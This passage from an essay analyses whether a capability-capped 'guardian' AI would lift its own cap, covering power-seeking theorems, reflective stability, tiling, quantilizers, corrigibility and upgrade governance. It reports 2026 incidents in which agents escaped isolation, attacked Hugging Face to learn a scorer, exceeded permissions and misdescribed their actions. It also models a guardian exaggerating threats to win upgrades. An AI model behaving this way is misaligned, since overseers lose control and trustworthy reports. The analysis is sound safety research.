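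Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Given only two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options, or makes several choices in a row, Gallow finds that she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, choices that leave her more options later, and keeping her present desires. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. Becoming smarter may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't tell what her smarter self will choose.

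Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, she would be foolish to stop and improve her mind first.

One commenter objected that the model left out actions that improve Sia's later position. In a world with a million time steps, for example, Sia could acquire technology early to make her later actions more powerful, and the commenter thought most random desires would give her reason to do so. Gallow replied that Sia's biases conflict here. More plans begin with a step that opens up later choices, but those plans are less predictable, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger. The commenter answered that nearly all the *best*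 plans might begin with better technology, even if any particular plan of that kind was no more likely than any other to be preferred. That seems logically right to me, though whether the best plans do begin that way depends on the world Sia lives in.

A guardian's builders choose its desires, so those desires are not random. If the guardian wants to stay ahead of its rivals, we can work out the threshold directly, and what Sia would probably do doesn't matter. Gallow's point about the drawbacks of retraining still holds, because a guardian that stopped work to retrain itself might miss a rival in the meantime or alarm the people who could switch it off. The bias he describes towards keeping one's desires also supports Salib's argument, since it gives the guardian a reason to avoid changes that might alter its goals.

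Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they're right, a guardian could risk changing its goals without being irrational, so its builders couldn't rely on its rationality to make it careful.

### Thorstad's five complaints

Several mathematical results, including the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, are meant to show that artificial agents will seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that they show much about catastrophe. His paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if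 he could get away with it.

His first complaint is that the theorems usually prove something weaker than the catastrophic claim. But the weaker result is enough to be a concern for a capped guardian, because a single forbidden upgrade breaks the cap, even if the guardian has no wish to rule anybody.

He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an AI's designers. That objection is weak in the case of a guardian, because its designers have deliberately given it a mission that greater ability would serve. They have also given it an inhibition, so the question is whether the mission or the inhibition is stronger.

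A third complaint is that the theorems describe agents without much moral understanding or motivation. But a conscience could make a guardian more likely to lift its cap. The guardian might well understand that lifting the cap would betray the people who trusted it, and still do so if it believed a rival was about to kill everyone. Many decent people would break a promise to prevent that.

Thorstad's "wise fool" complaint applies to the threshold. He thinks the theorems treat AIs as clever enough to defeat humanity but model their minds with tools too simple even for human thought. The threshold likewise treats a guardian as a calculator that multiplies probabilities. This suits Goertzel's design, which works by calculation, but a guardian built from a language model might follow its instructions out of habit, or break them for reasons that no formula captures.

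Finally, he points out that some of the modelled threats have simple technical fixes. Designers might find one for a guardian too, if they could make it indifferent to its own improvement or give it a limit it would choose to keep.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that power-seeking comes in degrees. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. This is reassuring about an ordinary AI that seeks power, but less so about a guardian, whose mission is to defeat every competitor.

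### AI agents outside their limits in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had communicated with one another, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. These 700 recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

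Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that the test's writers had accidentally made impossible. Such an agent can't succeed within the rules, so by the threshold's logic almost any way of breaking them is worth trying, unless the agent has a strong enough inhibition against it.

The agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, so their isolation had limited their ability as well as their contact with one another. They escaped that limit without any change to their weights. This is probably the closest parallel to a guardian that lifts its own cap.

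METR had three investigators at OpenAI for six days in total. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The general pattern seems well supported, but the explanations of motive deserve more caution.

According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of its next major model after internal tests found related problems. The model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and it sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting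 it overcome obstacles.

A guardian's builders would face a worse form of the same difficulty. They would want a very persistent guardian, because one that gives up easily is no use against a rival that is trying hard to hide. If training a model to be more persistent also makes it respect limits less, the builders might weaken the cap while making the guardian better at its job.

A breach can last for hours even when monitors catch it. In a separate incident on 20 September, another OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline during training, reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

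These cases are only indirect evidence about a capped guardian. The agents crossed limits on access and permission, not a deliberate cap on their ability. They were trying to pass a test or finish a task, and no rival was threatening to defeat them. The cause of their behaviour is also unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to know, after such incidents, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did, the agents may have broken rules because training had rewarded something similar, without working out that it would help. A guardian trained the same way might then lift its cap even while it was ahead of its rivals, though different training might make it behave better.

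A more direct experiment would give a model a mission, a limit on its own ability and a way to remove the limit, then make the mission steadily harder to achieve within the limit. If the threshold applies to the model, it should leave the limit alone at first and remove it more often as its chance of succeeding within the limit falls from 0.90 towards 0.50. If it removes the limit equally often throughout, something other than instrumental pressure is probably responsible.

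## Would a guardian keep its cap if it could rewrite itself?

A guardian may have a reason to lift its cap and still prefer to keep it. Its choice depends largely on where its builders put the cap.

A goal or limit is reflectively stable if an agent would keep it when free to examine and rewrite itself. The agent has to judge any rewrite by its current goals. A father who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him stop caring about them, even if he knew he would be content afterwards, but he would take one that cured his short sight. A guardian would likewise tend to keep its goals but remove any limit that serves none of them.

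Abram Demski argues in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that if an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are effectively in a fight with it. He therefore wants precautions that the AI would choose to keep, even if nobody plans to let it modify itself. This advice especially applies to a guardian, because its job may include breaking into secured computers.

### Outside the goals or inside them

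If the guardian's only goal were to stop rivals, and a separate program blocked every upgrade, the guardian would delete that program when it could. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a LessWrong post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, compares this to modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and lives under the law, but can stop the law applying to him whenever he likes.

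The builders could instead write the cap into the goals, as a cost that the guardian wants to avoid. Say that failing in its mission costs the guardian 1, and that each unit of capability above the cap costs it *L*. If the guardian stays at its cap, a rival will win with probability *d*. Each added unit halves that probability. A guardian that adds *n* units then expects to lose

*d*/2^*n* + *L* × *n*.

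With *d* = 0.5 and *L* = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 at the cap. It is lowest, at 0.325, when the guardian adds two units.

This guardian would not delete its penalty on growth. Without the penalty it would keep growing, perhaps by ten units, but the guardian making the decision still has the penalty and counts those ten units as a loss of 1, as bad as certain defeat. It would still add its two units, so the penalty is reflectively stable but the cap is not.

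### How large should the penalty be?

The table shows how many units the guardian would add for different penalties and threats.

| Penalty per unit (*L*) | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small penalty doesn't keep the cap in place even against a minor threat. A moderate penalty, like the inhibition discussed earlier, keeps it in place only in quiet times, and the guardian grows more in worse emergencies. The probability *d* is the guardian's own estimate, so anyone who can make a threat look bigger than it is can make the guardian grow.

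At *L* = 0.6 the guardian never grows, because the first unit can cut the risk by at most 0.5. Even if a rival is 90 per cent likely to win and ten more units would make the danger negligible, this guardian will not grow and will probably lose. The builders might accept that, but only if they believed an uncapped guardian was about as bad as a victorious rival, and then it is hard to see why they would build a guardian.

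The number 0.6 works only because one unit halves the risk. If one unit could turn certain defeat into certain victory, *L* would have to exceed 1. Builders who don't know how much a unit might help could be tempted to make the penalty infinite. But almost anything a guardian does, including reading a captured laboratory's notes, has some tiny chance of making it more capable. An infinite penalty multiplied by a tiny chance is still infinite, so every option looks equally bad and the guardian can't choose among them. If its builders tell it to minimise the chance of growth before considering anything else, its best move is probably to switch itself off.

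The builders could escape this by having the guardian ignore chances below, say, one in a million. But then it could take a million small risks of growth, each small enough for it to ignore.

### "My ability" or "any system's ability"?

The penalty also has to specify *whose* capability counts. If it counts only the guardian's own, a guardian at 100 units can build a successor at 150, give it the same mission and pay nothing. A comment below Armstrong's post makes a similar point about an agent that can't change its own code, which might simply build a more dangerous one. (Salib's argument that an AI would fear its successor gives some protection here, though less when the guardian is losing.)

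Counting every system's capability, including the guardian's, may not close the loophole. It combines the guardian's mission and its cap into a single goal, that no system anywhere should exceed 100 units, but a guardian might break its own cap to serve that goal. Suppose that three hidden projects each have a 50 per cent chance of passing 100. If the guardian stays at its cap, the expected number of systems above the limit is 1.5. If it upgrades itself to 130 and stops all three, there will be only one, the guardian itself. A guardian whose goal is to minimise the number of such systems will therefore upgrade.

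Human morality has a familiar way to avoid this result. Most people think they shouldn't kill one innocent person to prevent two murders, because the rule against killing forbids each person to kill but doesn't require anyone to minimise the total number of killings. The builders could give the guardian a similar rule that it must never *cause* a system to exceed 100 units, whatever other people do.

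Whether the guardian would keep such a rule depends on how broadly it defines "cause". If the rule covers only direct acts, such as training a larger model, the guardian could delete the rule and then train the model. If it covers everything the guardian can foresee, deleting the rule would break it, so the guardian would have a reason to keep it, as the builders want. But the rule would then forbid many other actions too, such as raiding a laboratory when its best researchers may move to a better-funded one. If even remote contributions count, the rule is again close to the infinite penalty.

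A rule against causing any stronger system to exist would also clash with Goertzel's plan for the guardian to hand over to a more intelligent AI. The builders would need to add an exception for the handover, and the guardian would have a reason to find out how much that exception permits.

### Can a guardian trust its rewritten self?

Even a guardian that aims to keep its cap could lose it by accident when it rewrites itself. Demski calls the general question of which properties survive such changes the tiling problem. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them won't give them up when it modifies itself or builds a successor, so they repeat across generations like tiles on a floor.

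Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question in 2013 using agents that rely on proof. A guardian of this kind would act only after proving that the act is safe. If it considered a rewrite that would also act only on proofs from the same axioms, it couldn't check the new version's future actions one at a time, because the new version is meant to be cleverer and will think of things the present one can't. It would need a general guarantee that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. The LessWrong reference page *tiling agents* describes trust between generations in the same terms.

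Both versions use the same axioms, so the guardian needs a guarantee about its own proofs. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules that out. It shows that a consistent system of the usual kind can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. If the guardian could prove that statement for every X, it could prove every X, including "this missile is harmless". So a guardian that requires proof can't approve an equal this way. It could approve a version with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

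I doubt that builders could rely on Löb's theorem to cap a guardian's growth, though it seems to mean that the guardian would turn down any rewrite as good as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves found partial ways around this obstacle, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more practical proposal that a self-improving AI give up exact proof and accept approximate trust in its successor over a limited period. On that view, Löb's theorem limits self-improvement without preventing it. A guardian that is losing to a rival may also accept a successor on much weaker grounds than a proof.

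Demski has lost interest in the logical approach and now prefers results about probability. *Understanding Trust*, which he wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, proves that an agent that chooses a policy in advance for every situation it might meet never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem assumes that the agent's initial beliefs are coherent and that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it already knows everything that follows from those beliefs.

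The theorem assumes an omniscient agent, which already draws every conclusion perfectly and so has nothing to gain from a better mind. A capped guardian has a worse mind than it could have, so the theorem leaves out the main reason it might rewrite itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript, offers a proof that an agent without omniscience could do almost as well, with the average advantage of modifying itself shrinking towards zero as it learns. Even if the proof is right, that advantage could still be large on rare occasions, such as when a strong rival arrives.

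The 2024 version of the theory also treated self-modification as a special class of action with known and certain effects. In *understanding trust project update* (2026), Demski describes a 2025 sequel, *Communication & Trust*, in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own thinking. That is closer to a guardian's situation, because a guardian might damage its own judgement just by reading something a rival had planted. Demski considers the sequel an incremental improvement. In 2024, he thought tiling results were a long way from giving non-obvious advice about real systems, and he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing them.

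### Testing each rewrite

A guardian that can't prove a rewrite is safe might test it instead. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a "gate", a program that reads each proposed update and must always stop and answer yes or no. The paper proves that no gate can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else.

The proof constructs an update that contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on the update's own code. The update behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. A gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible.

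Moser and colleagues extend the result to any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some programs score higher than others. Whether a program stays within its cap can be such a score, if the cap limits behaviour. So no gate could perfectly separate the rewrites that stay within such a cap from those that don't.

This is less alarming for a guardian than for most AI systems, because its gate can err toward rejecting rewrites. A gate that rejects everything never lets a bad rewrite through. It also rejects the good ones, but that matters only if the guardian needs them to keep up with its rivals.

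A gate can be correct about a limited test, such as how the new version behaves in its first million steps. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates that each improve the test score and make the true score worse. This could happen to Goertzel's guardian. He would let it change slowly, and it could pass a sensible test every month for decades while its respect for the cap weakened.

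### Would a less ambitious goal help?

The guardian described so far pursues its mission as hard as its penalty allows. The builders might prefer a *satisficer*, which is satisfied once its expected result reaches a target, to a *maximiser*, which always seeks the best result it can get. For example, they could tell the guardian to be 99 per cent sure that no rival will succeed, and to aim no higher.

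Armstrong's post argues that such a guardian, a satisficer, might rewrite itself as a maximiser. A maximiser with the same goal would do at least as well, so this is an easy way to reach the target. The satisficer needn't prefer this method to others, but nothing in its goal counts against it.

One commenter gave a case in which an agent can reach its goal only by rewriting itself. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. She enters a game in which she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. Sally knows she would accept the nine, since nine satisfies her, so her expected total is only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect nine, so Sally rewrites herself into one before the game begins.

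Another reader replied that an agent could avoid the problem by choosing its whole strategy at the start. Armstrong accepted the point, but noted that such an agent would still behave like a maximiser in many situations. Several others thought he had defined satisficers unfairly. They argued that an agent whose goal gives no credit beyond nine paperclips gains nothing by becoming one that pursues more. Armstrong agreed, and called such an agent a maximiser with a bounded goal.

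For a guardian, the bounded goal helps only while the guardian is meeting its target. If it is already 99.5 per cent sure that no rival will succeed, it doesn't need to do more. If a new rival pushes that figure down to 80 per cent, the guardian is below its target and will look for ways to get back. An upgrade is an obvious one, and the goal doesn't rule it out because it puts no limit on the means.

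Armstrong also considered a satisficer that must never let its confidence fall below the target. He thought that once it reached the target, it would blind itself or turn itself off so that no new information could lower its confidence. A guardian with this goal would stop looking for rivals.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different kind of restraint, called a "quantilizer". MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. A quantilizer avoids extreme solutions by staying close to ordinary behaviour. It ranks the actions a person might plausibly take by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, giving more weight to those a person would be more likely to take.

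This guarantees a limit on how often a quantilizer acts disastrously. Suppose that a human official would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, and that *q* is 1 per cent. At worst, all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1 per cent, so the quantilizer would choose one at most once in 10,000 decisions. If officials would order it to rewrite itself as a maximiser once in a million decisions, the same limit applies to that action, so the quantilizer would rarely remove its own restraint even if it didn't value it.

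But a busy guardian makes many decisions. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 10,000 independent decisions have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. Demski thinks soft optimisation of this kind is a critical safety tool, but he leaves making it tile to further research.

The guarantee also depends on people's ordinary behaviour being fairly safe. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't forget their own common mistakes. Nobody has ever policed all the world's AI projects, so nobody knows which ordinary mistakes matter at that scale. An inspector's mistake that cuts the power to one building is a local inconvenience, but it may cause a famine if a guardian copies it in ten thousand cities at once. If Yudkowsky is right that the job needs actions no human would have thought of, a quantilizer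 can't do it, because it almost never takes such actions.

### When the cap stops making sense

A guardian could keep the exact wording of its cap, but the cap would stop working if the words no longer referred to anything. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent's goal may refer to things in its model of the world, so the goal may no longer be well defined if the agent replaces that model with a better one. The agent then has to decide what the goal means before it can plan.

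Suppose a guardian's cap limits the number of operations "its processors" may perform each second, and the guardian later learns to get answers from a physical device that has no separate operations to count. It would be unclear whether the device is within the limit or the limit doesn't apply to it. The meaning of "itself" could also become unclear. A guardian with a million copies, several thousand tools and a staff of human engineers who do what it recommends might divide the world up quite differently from its designers, and might find no single thing in its new model that matches what they meant by "itself".

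This can happen even if the guardian never rewrites itself. It only has to learn, so a growth cap that left room for learning wouldn't prevent it. Stopping the guardian from learning would, but its rivals will keep inventing things that its original model of the world doesn't include, and it has to learn about them to outmatch those rivals.

De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for carrying a goal over into a new model of the world. A guardian's builders would want this procedure to make the guardian interpret a limit strictly when its meaning is in doubt, and preferably ask them. Demski hopes that recent work on how concepts form will eventually lead to definitions of agency and corrigibility that survive such changes.

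### Accepting correction

A guardian that asks its builders what the cap means already has a useful disposition. Christiano has argued that corrigibility, the acceptance of correction, can reinforce itself. An AI that wants to do what its overseers would like has a reason to stay correctable when it builds a successor or changes its own code, because they would like it to stay correctable. If it starts out slightly wrong, it will help them find the fault, so small errors tend to shrink, whereas a small error in a fixed goal could last forever.

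A corrigible guardian would keep its cap because the people in charge want it to. Its builders wouldn't have to choose *L*. They also wouldn't need a definition of self-improvement that covers every case, because the guardian would ask the people in charge when a new case came up.

Yudkowsky is much less hopeful. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that corrigibility conflicts with the ordinary logic of pursuing goals, since an agent that lets itself be switched off usually achieves less. The objection does not apply to Christiano's agent if its real goal is to be helpful in his sense. But training may produce an agent that has a different real goal and has learned that accepting correction earns approval. That agent would start outside the region where errors shrink.

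The guardian's work also strains corrigibility in other ways. Demski treats corrigibility as a question of whether an AI will choose to interfere with human decisions, and a guardian exists to interfere with some of them. It has to defer to one group of people and override another. If a general in the first group secretly starts a rival project, the guardian must decide which group he now belongs to. Its builders can give it a list of names, but people are likely to fight over who is on it.

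The guardian may also have too little time to get approval for an upgrade. Suppose a rival will escape in ten minutes, the overseers are asleep, and the guardian is confident they would approve an upgrade if it could reach them. If it acts on that prediction, it has lifted its own cap, but if it waits for an actual answer, the rival escapes. Builders who care about the cap should require an actual answer and keep an overseer on duty at all times to give one.

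### Having no preference about its own ability

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have *incomplete* preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. Many people feel this way about two very different careers. Someone who can't choose between law and music usually still can't choose if the law firm offers another hundred pounds, but the extra money would settle the matter if they thought the two careers equally good.

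Thornley is concerned with shutdown. His agent has preferences between futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between futures in which it shuts down at different times. It therefore tries to do its work well for as long as it runs, and won't give up anything to delay its shutdown or bring it forward.

The idea could be adapted to a cap by giving the guardian preferences only between futures in which its own ability is the same. It would then do its best at its present level and wouldn't give up anything to rise above it. Rewriting itself always takes a little time and computation, so in principle a very small obstacle would be enough to stop it. Unlike a penalty, this restraint wouldn't weaken as the threat grew, because the guardian wouldn't prefer winning at 130 units to losing at 100.

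That is also the difficulty, because a guardian with no preference between those two futures will accept defeat at its cap, just as it would with a very large penalty. Thornley's original version is worse for this purpose. A guardian that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown won't defend itself, so a rival only has to reach the shutdown switch. People could guard the switch, but they would have to keep a rival's AI out, and the guardian wouldn't be motivated to help them.

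The guardian also might not keep its preferences incomplete. While they are incomplete, it can make a series of choices, each permissible, that leaves it with a worse result than another it could have had. It might avoid this by remembering its earlier choices and refusing to complete a bad series. Or it might revise its preferences until it could rank everything, including levels of its own ability.

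### An agent with no use for the outside world

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), an agent that would learn to have no ambitions beyond the room it works in.

BoMAI works in episodes. During each one, a human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room and gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's reward, and it receives all of that reward before its actions can affect the outside world. It therefore gains nothing from power over the outside world or from an upgrade that finishes after the episode ends, though a quick upgrade during the episode might still help it.

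BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for a whole episode when BoMAI expects to learn enough from that episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it asks for help less and less often. Under a further assumption, which they examined in experiments, BoMAI also eventually learns that changing the outside world won't increase its reward.

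The result holds only "eventually", so BoMAI may believe otherwise before then. The proofs about its ability also assume that a true model of the world is among the hypotheses it starts with, so it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run it, but they hope that practical systems could inherit its safer features.

A guardian can't stay in a sealed room, but it might have an adviser that does, such as BoMAI. Each morning an operator could bring in satellite images and shipping records, ask for a list of suspicious sites, reward the best-argued list and take it to the inspectors. BoMAI would then learn to produce lists that convince the operator, who hasn't visited any of the sites. The operator could instead withhold the reward until the inspectors return, but the reward would then depend on what they find, which would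 again give BoMAI a reason to care about the outside world.

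## Who could raise the cap, and how?

A guardian AI that keeps to its cap will eventually fall behind a growing rival unless people raise the cap in time. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would change as people gained confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities developed. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far exceeded what people can understand. They think society should decide how far AI may go, but they do not say how anyone would enforce the decision.

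### An upgrade in six steps

A complete upgrade procedure for a guardian would have six steps.

1. *Trigger.* Something observable starts the process, such as an estimate that the guardian's lead has fallen below an agreed figure.
2. *Proposal.* Engineers name the new cap, explain why a smaller increase wouldn't be enough, and write a safety case.
3. *Independent testing.* People who didn't build the new version, and who gain nothing if it passes, look for faults in it and in the safety case.
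4. *Authorisation.* A named body accepts or rejects the proposal by a deadline.
5. *Staged deployment.* The new version works in isolation first, then alongside the old one, and gets control of the robots last.
6. *A way back.* Engineers keep the old version ready to take over again, along with records of what the new one has done.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people.

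AI companies already use parts of this procedure for ordinary models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next one. The model first trains in a sealed environment without live internet access, then OpenAI's employees use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get it. Teams of the company's strongest models also try to break out of the sealed environment to test whether it would hold.

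IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, staff recovering from a misaligned model should be able to trace every later use of it, such as data it generated or answers it graded, so that they can remove its influence. For a guardian, that would include the software it wrote, the suspects it cleared and any successor it helped to test.

### Handover, chains and scaffolding

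Goertzel's proposal for an AI Nanny includes very little about how its cap could be raised. The Nanny must listen to people who think it has misread its goals, but that doesn't cover someone who only thinks its cap is too low. The main change he plans is a handover to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. His mandate doesn't require that AI to be friendly, and it doesn't specify who chooses it. A guardian that followed the mandate literally could therefore comply in its last year by handing over to a more intelligent rival.

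If nobody has solved the hard problems after 200 years, Goertzel suggests relaunching the guardian for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. By then the original design would be 200 years out of date. If people instead learn to build a friendly superintelligence after only 20 years, he accepts that they would have to wait another 180 and recommends patience. But the wording "within 200 years" seems to permit an earlier handover, which would probably be safer than having the guardian spend 180 years policing people who know how to build something more intelligent than itself.

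Stuart Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2008) proposes a way for people to approve many small steps. It describes a chain of AIs, each slightly more intelligent than the last, that connects humans to a superintelligence. People check the first AI, which they can understand, and each AI checks the next. The AI at the top works out what a moral system would lead to, and people decide whether they would accept the result. Armstrong thinks humans are clueless about predicting such consequences but good at judging them. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong said this approach reduces friendliness to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

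*AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, lists his responses to a failed chain. If any AI in the chain is called untrustworthy, by itself or by someone else, people should collect diagnostic information and start again from scratch. They should also start again if the chain passes its checks but behaves badly. If the chain can prevent a shutdown, they can only negotiate. If it breaks without anyone noticing, "we're probably doomed".

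Starting again is sensible in a research project but dangerous for a guardian. Suppose the first version began with ten times its strongest rival's effective compute, and the rival's then grew 6x a year for five years. If people went back to that first version, the rival would have nearly 800 times its effective compute. Armstrong also expects that the chain might report that it is slowing progress too much, leaving people to accept either the limit or an AI they can't trust. An approaching rival would push them towards the untrusted AI.

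Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, would rely on proof. He compares AI development to building a stone arch, which is unstable until it is complete, so builders support it with a wooden form that they later remove. People would likewise begin with limited AI systems that they can prove safe. These systems would help design more powerful and less limited successors, and help prove that the successors are safe too. The finished infrastructure would include a kind of guardian that detects harmful systems and stops them. Omohundro hopes it could watch only for precisely specified dangers and provably keep everything else private.

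Unlike a chain of trust, a proof doesn't require people to trust the AI that wrote it, because a simple program can check the proof however clever its author was. But somebody first has to state exactly what needs proving. An earlier set of Omohundro's slides, Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), calls for proofs that a program will run only on specified hardware and use only specified resources. Those properties would help enforce a cap on computation, but nobody knows how to state "stops rivals without harming people" that precisely.

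*Safeguarded AI*, a related plan from the British research agency ARIA, proposes that people use frontier AI to help build a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. People could build a new gatekeeper for each upgrade to the guardian, but each new gatekeeper would have to understand a more capable guardian.

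### How often must the cap rise?

Suppose each upgrade gives the guardian ten times the effective compute of its strongest rival, and the guardian must at least match that rival to do its job. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the next upgrade must arrive within ln(10) / ln(*g*) years. The table uses the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, plus a slower rate for rivals whose research the guardian has cut to a tenth. The last column assumes each upgrade has an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that testers miss.

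| Rival's yearly gain | Time between upgrades | Upgrades in 200 years | Chance that none introduces a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x (suppressed) | 13 years | 15 | 86% |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 95 | 38% |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 155 | 21% |
| 60x | 0.6 years | 355 | 3% |

On average, the cap has to rise as fast as the strongest rival does. If the rival's effective compute grew 6x a year, the cap would be about 60 million times higher after ten years. It would then limit only how much the guardian could grow without approval, not how capable it eventually became. That is still useful, because people can test each version before it takes charge. But if the public had agreed to a "mildly superhuman" guardian, it would have ended up with something very different.

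If raising the cap takes six months and the rival gains 6x a year, the guardian's lead shrinks by a factor of 2.4 during the process, so people have to start while the lead is at least 2.4x. If the rival gained 60x a year, they would have to start before the lead fell below 7.7x, about three weeks after the previous upgrade.

People also soon lose the option of returning to the old version. At 6x growth a year, if they wait to replace it until the rival has caught up, it will be 2.4 times behind the rival six months later. If they upgraded earlier, for instance when the lead had fallen to three times, the old version would stay ahead for another seven months, long enough for some hidden faults in the new one to appear. But upgrades would then come every eight months instead of every fifteen.

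Larger upgrades would be needed less often, since a hundredfold lead lasts twice as long as a tenfold one, but each would be a bigger jump from a system people know to one they don't. Armstrong's chain needs smaller jumps because each AI has to understand the next. If an AI could vouch only for a successor with at most twice its effective compute, the chain would need a new AI about every five months to keep up with a rival gaining 6x a year.

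### When the guardian supplies the evidence

The people deciding on an upgrade would depend heavily on the guardian's reports about its rivals. A guardian that wanted more capability could exaggerate the threat. It might also do so without intending to deceive, if its training had rewarded it for treating ambiguous evidence as alarming.

Suppose a rival strong enough to justify an upgrade exists in 5 per cent of years. An honest guardian detects it 95 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. After an alarm, the chance that the rival exists is only 50 per cent. If separate inspectors with the same error rates but independent mistakes also find the rival, the chance rises to 95 per cent. Inspectors who only reread the guardian's files would add much less. If the guardian would raise the alarm whatever it saw, its alarm alone would leave the chance at 5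 per cent.

Anthropic considers a similar problem for its own models in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind assessments of their own risks, and might be good at manipulating it. The company recommends very high standards of evidence in that case, including careful analysis of whether AI has tampered with the key evidence. For some reports it also requires an outside reviewer who knows how safety tests can mislead and has no financial interest in the company.

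OpenAI's guidelines go further in requiring a "dissent report" from someone outside the team responsible for the safety case, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. That person looks for weaknesses in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. Staff must keep records of the AI agents' activity that nobody can alter, and auditors get enough access to check the claims.

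A guardian's overseers could pay a permanent team to argue that the threat is smaller than the guardian reports. The team would need its own satellites, power meters and informants. This is probably the best remedy available, though the team couldn't confirm the existence of a rival that only the guardian is capable enough to detect. The guardian could direct inspectors to the rival's site, but if they can get inside and switch off the power, raising the cap may be unnecessary.

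### Checking something more capable

After three tenfold upgrades, the guardian has a thousand times the effective compute of the version people first tested, while the testers may have improved much less.

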